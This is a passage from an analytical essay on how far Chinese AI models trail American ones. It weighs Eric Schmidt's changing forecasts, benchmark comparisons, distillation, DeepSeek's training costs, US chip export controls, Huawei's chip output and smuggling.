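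Some of the shortest time lags are for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that they had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla gave the same figure for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In Epoch AI's comparison, the four-month lag corresponded to a gap of eight points, nearly the same gap as an eight-month lag in December 2025. The leading models were improving faster than before, so a follower could trail by the same number of points but half as many months.

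### What the measures miss

These measurements use release dates, but a company may have a model working for months before the public can use it. If OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for ten months, the 14-month lag of May 2024 would be the two years Schmidt claimed. He knew the American laboratories well and may have had their unreleased work in mind, although he never said so. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the measured gap could be too small or too large. Restricted models can also affect the gap. In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use when it appeared in April 2026, scored 57 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

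Developers can also train for the tests. A model may have seen the questions during training, or its developer may have tuned it to the style that Arena voters like. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that Arena rankings partly reflect such tuning. It also cites a review that found up to 42 percent of the questions in one widely used benchmark invalid. In CAISI's table, the Chinese models were six or seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and about 35 behind on the non-public one. Training for the public test could explain the difference, but the non-public test may simply be harder. The Chinese models also did badly on the hacking challenges, even though those are public, while Kimi K3 did very well on a private test of office work.

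American companies also overstate their models' performance. SPAR, a research programme that had compared 194 pairs of results by March 2026, found that developers' own scores averaged five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries. It also found that the size of the gap varied almost fivefold depending on the measure used.

A Chinese model trained on the outputs of an American one, a practice called distillation, may be as good as its score suggests, but the score is then weaker evidence of what its developer could have built alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese performance into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through means including distillation and smuggled chips. They think it is more useful to ask how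 the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A developer that depended on copying would slow down too, so it might stay a short time behind but never be able to take the lead. Schmidt's SCSP also discusses distillation in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain Kimi K3's uneven results. American companies safeguard their public models against helping with serious hacking, so a developer copying them would find far fewer good examples of hacking than of office work or web design.

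## How commentators judged the reversal and the chip controls

Schmidt's change of mind attracted little comment. Reporters noted it, Chinese state media repeated the part favorable to China, and commentators turned to DeepSeek and the export controls. They rarely mentioned Schmidt, but they were disputing his second claim, that a shortage of chips was holding China back.

### The reception

The Harvard Crimson compared Schmidt's remarks of November 2024 with those he made at the same forum 13 months earlier, when he said the United States was ahead. It did not ask whether his earlier estimate had been right at the time. It also reported him as saying that Chinese firms had matched American hardware by building powerful chips of their own. However, the words it quoted, about assembling "enough chips", do not specify who made them, and DeepSeek was relying on Nvidia's.

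In January 2025 TechCrunch compared Schmidt's Washington Post article with his claim from the year before. Xinhua reported that DeepSeek had impressed the former head of Google and repeated the phrase "turning point", but it left out his earlier estimate, so readers weren't told that he had changed his mind. The state broadcaster CGTN ran Xinhua's text almost word for word.

The closest scrutiny of Schmidt's dealings with China came in April 2024, before the reversal. *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, used tax filings to show that a foundation he controls with his wife put nearly $17 million into a fund in 2019. The fund channels money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm whose holdings included Alibaba and Baidu. Schmidt was chairing the US government's AI commission at the time. His think tank, SCSP,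 is a programme of the same foundation, so the group argued that Chinese AI companies might be indirectly funding an organisation that warns against them.

The group accused Schmidt of inconsistency, not of misjudging the gap. An investor who believes that Chinese AI companies are strong could consistently buy shares in them and warn Washington about them, though Schmidt's holdings are still a conflict of interest. The group made a stronger case when it criticised him, as Toner, Xiao and Ding had in 2023, for using fear of China as an argument against regulation. It quoted him saying in 2021, "Why don't we wait until something bad happens".

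Few commentators assessed his record as a forecaster in any depth, and praise for admitting his mistake is just as hard to find.

### The $5.6 million figure

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 for $5.6 million. Huw Roberts compared this with an estimated $78 million for GPT-4o in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. When investors took notice in January, American tech stocks lost $1 trillion in value in a day.

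The $5.6 million is what DeepSeek would have paid to rent the chips for a single training run. Data Center Dynamics points out that the company didn't rent its servers and that this wasn't its only run. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The figure also leaves out wages, hardware purchases, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. One can fairly compare it with the cost of another model's final training run, but not with the billions an American company spends in a year.

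Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his January 2025 essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. He estimated that the cost of a given level of performance fell about fourfold a year. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so an equally good model should now cost a third or a quarter as much. He allowed a further factor of two because V3 was weaker than Claude. V3 could therefore cost about an eighth as much as Claude and still be "totally 'on trend'", as quoted by Data Center Dynamics. Eight times V3's cost of $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his account of what Claude cost.

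RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, gives figures that imply the same rate. They write that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, a 1.4-fold increase each year. Together, these cut the cost of a given result by a factor of four each year.

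Amodei's calculation is open to question because he wouldn't give Claude's exact cost, the factor of two was his own judgement, and his company competes with DeepSeek. If GPT-4o did cost $78 million, V3 was 14 times cheaper, which is more than the trend explains. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation think tank, put the ratio at about ten in testimony to a House subcommittee that April (Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). DeepSeek probably did somewhat better than the trend, but nowhere near as well as comparing millions with billions suggests.

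Amodei did think DeepSeek had changed which companies could build models at or near the frontier. He told Schneider, the host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that three to five American companies had been able to do so, and that one Chinese company now could too.

### DeepSeek's chips

In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Yasir Atalan wrote that R1 had appeared "contrary to what export controls promised." The conventional view had been that American companies led partly because they could afford enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, an advantage the controls were supposed to protect. Others went further. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress because its engineers were learning to do more with less. The venture capital firm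 a16z thought DeepSeek had shown that the Biden administration's approach was counterproductive.

The best reply to these critics concerns which chips DeepSeek had and when it got them. According to RAND, the company had a cluster of 10,000 A100s from before the controls, and it said it had trained V3 on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and left the computing power unchanged. Amodei said Anthropic noticed quite early that developers could train models in ways that got around the slow links.

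Lin and Heim say that the Commerce Department recognized its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to ban the H800. If it had acted sooner, DeepSeek might have had to use the H20, a Chinese-market chip with less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance. V3 is therefore evidence about a rule with a loophole, and it reveals little about the stricter rule that followed. Roberts made the same argument against those who called DeepSeek a turning point, and added that Western companies could copy its published methods and run them on more chips.

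This is a good defence of the controls, but it weakens Schmidt's earlier explanation. If the controls had barely begun to hold China back by the end of 2024, they can't have caused much of the lag he blamed on them in 2023 and early 2024.

Amodei also defended the controls by telling Schneider that they weren't designed to keep a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He said they could keep it from getting a million, which would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to hide. He cited an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, that DeepSeek had around 50,000 chips, including some 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek had not confirmed this. It couldn't have bought H100s legally in China, so he supposed that smugglers or a shell company abroad had supplied them.

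On this view, DeepSeek's success is not evidence that the controls had failed, because they would not be properly tested until the best models needed a million chips. By the same reasoning, supporters of the controls cannot claim much success before then.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the clearest testimony that the controls did hurt. Fist quotes him as saying that the company's problem "has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips". Schmidt had blamed both chips and money for China's lag. Liang agreed only about the chips, but a hedge fund backed DeepSeek, so he may have had less trouble finding money than other Chinese founders.

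Lin and Heim also answered the argument that scarcity makes engineers inventive. If having less computing power led to better ideas, they wrote, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field. This refutes a cruder claim than most critics were making. Lin and Heim accept that a shortage can push engineers to save computing power while also leaving them less of it for experiments, but they don't measure which effect is larger.

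The two sides' policy positions were closer than their headlines. Atalan expected the controls to limit how widely Chinese companies could offer their models, because answering users' questions also takes a lot of chips. He wanted narrower rules and better enforcement. ITIF (2025), another Washington think tank, argued that sweeping chip controls were speeding up China's rise, but it wanted to keep the restrictions on the machines that make advanced chips.

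### Huawei and the shares of compute

By 2026 there were better figures for each country's computing power. Epoch AI estimated that the share of the world's AI computing power owned by Chinese companies had fallen to just over 5 percent by the end of 2025, less than the share owned by any one of the largest American cloud companies.

Huawei could not make up the difference. In June, David Feith, a former Trump administration official who favours tighter controls, estimated in Senate testimony that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year (Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). That is roughly 1 to 2 percent of the US figure of 6.89 million. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's newest chips at under 1 percent of the computing capacity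 its American competitors produce.

Feith said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. At Aspen in 2024, Schmidt had predicted a ratio of five, and then ten. So he was about right on chips, but the lag between models shrank, although he had expected it to grow. A shortage of chips may still have slowed China, but it can't by itself explain the size of the gap between models at any time.

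One reason is that Chinese companies use many chips that don't appear in the official sales figures. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle figure was 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. If Epoch AI's 5 percent leaves these out, adding them would raise it to only about 7.5 percent. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule in May 2025, their subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could apparently even buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's best chips, until the Commerce Department issued a clarification a year later.

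Feith took the smuggling and Chinese executives' complaints as signs of "a policy that is biting". Both suggest that chips were scarce, but if smugglers supplied a third of China's computing power, the policy was also failing to keep many chips out.

### American policy since DeepSeek

The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times after R1. According to Feith, it blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December agreed to sales of the H200, a much better chip. In January 2026 it began considering H200 licences case by case.

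Beijing then became an obstacle. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached China only in August, under Chinese import licences that required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

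Feith had suggested in June why China might turn chips away despite being short of them. Beijing might want to force Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, and some people there might be holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other routes.

The first of these possibilities fits the critics' main long-term argument, that the controls persuaded China to build its own chip industry. Tech Policy Press and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* both make this case. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards more than 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Feith replied that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable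 American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance was older than the chip rules. China would therefore likely have tried to build its own chip industry anyway, but the controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Huawei's chips while they were still inferior.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) blamed American policy for forcing Chinese companies to concentrate on cheap, open models. If so, the controls Schmidt had recommended helped produce the models he later expected most countries to use.

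In November 2026 the Commerce Department acted to restrict Chinese companies' renting of computing power overseas. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for many sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Overseas data centres with Chinese customers must identify who is using their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If renting was an important reason for China's progress, the rule should slow that progress, though probably not for some time.

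### Earlier warnings

Schmidt could have seen the change coming before November 2024. Hodan Omaar wrote in *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, an August 2024 ITIF report, that Chinese models were closing the gap and that export controls had met with "limited success". Omaar cited the June results of SuperCLUE, a benchmark of Chinese-language ability. GPT-4o scored 81, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B tied at 77, and DeepSeek-V2 scored 76. A Chinese-language test probably favours Chinese models, but American models had held the top four places in April.

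Omaar also described a much busier industry than Schmidt had. At Aspen that July, Schmidt had said that only ByteDance and Alibaba were doing significant training of large models. Omaar listed five Chinese start-ups, each worth more than $1 billion, that were building such models, and DeepSeek was not one of the five. She still put the American models ahead, and she quoted the co-founder of one Chinese start-up, who called the gap with GPT-4 "significant".

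American developers were also watching DeepSeek. Amodei told Schneider in February 2025 that Anthropic had considered DeepSeek the likely leader in China for over a year. Anthropic had formed that view before Schmidt told Bloomberg that the United States was two or three years ahead.

Fist told the House subcommittee that DeepSeek's impact "caught Washington off guard", even though the company had published its research and was known to rely on American chips. Huawei had also surprised American officials in 2023 by releasing a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than they had expected. Fist blamed a shortage of technical experts in government, which had left officials dependent on DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do. Schmidt had less excuse, because he chaired a think tank devoted to technology competition with China.
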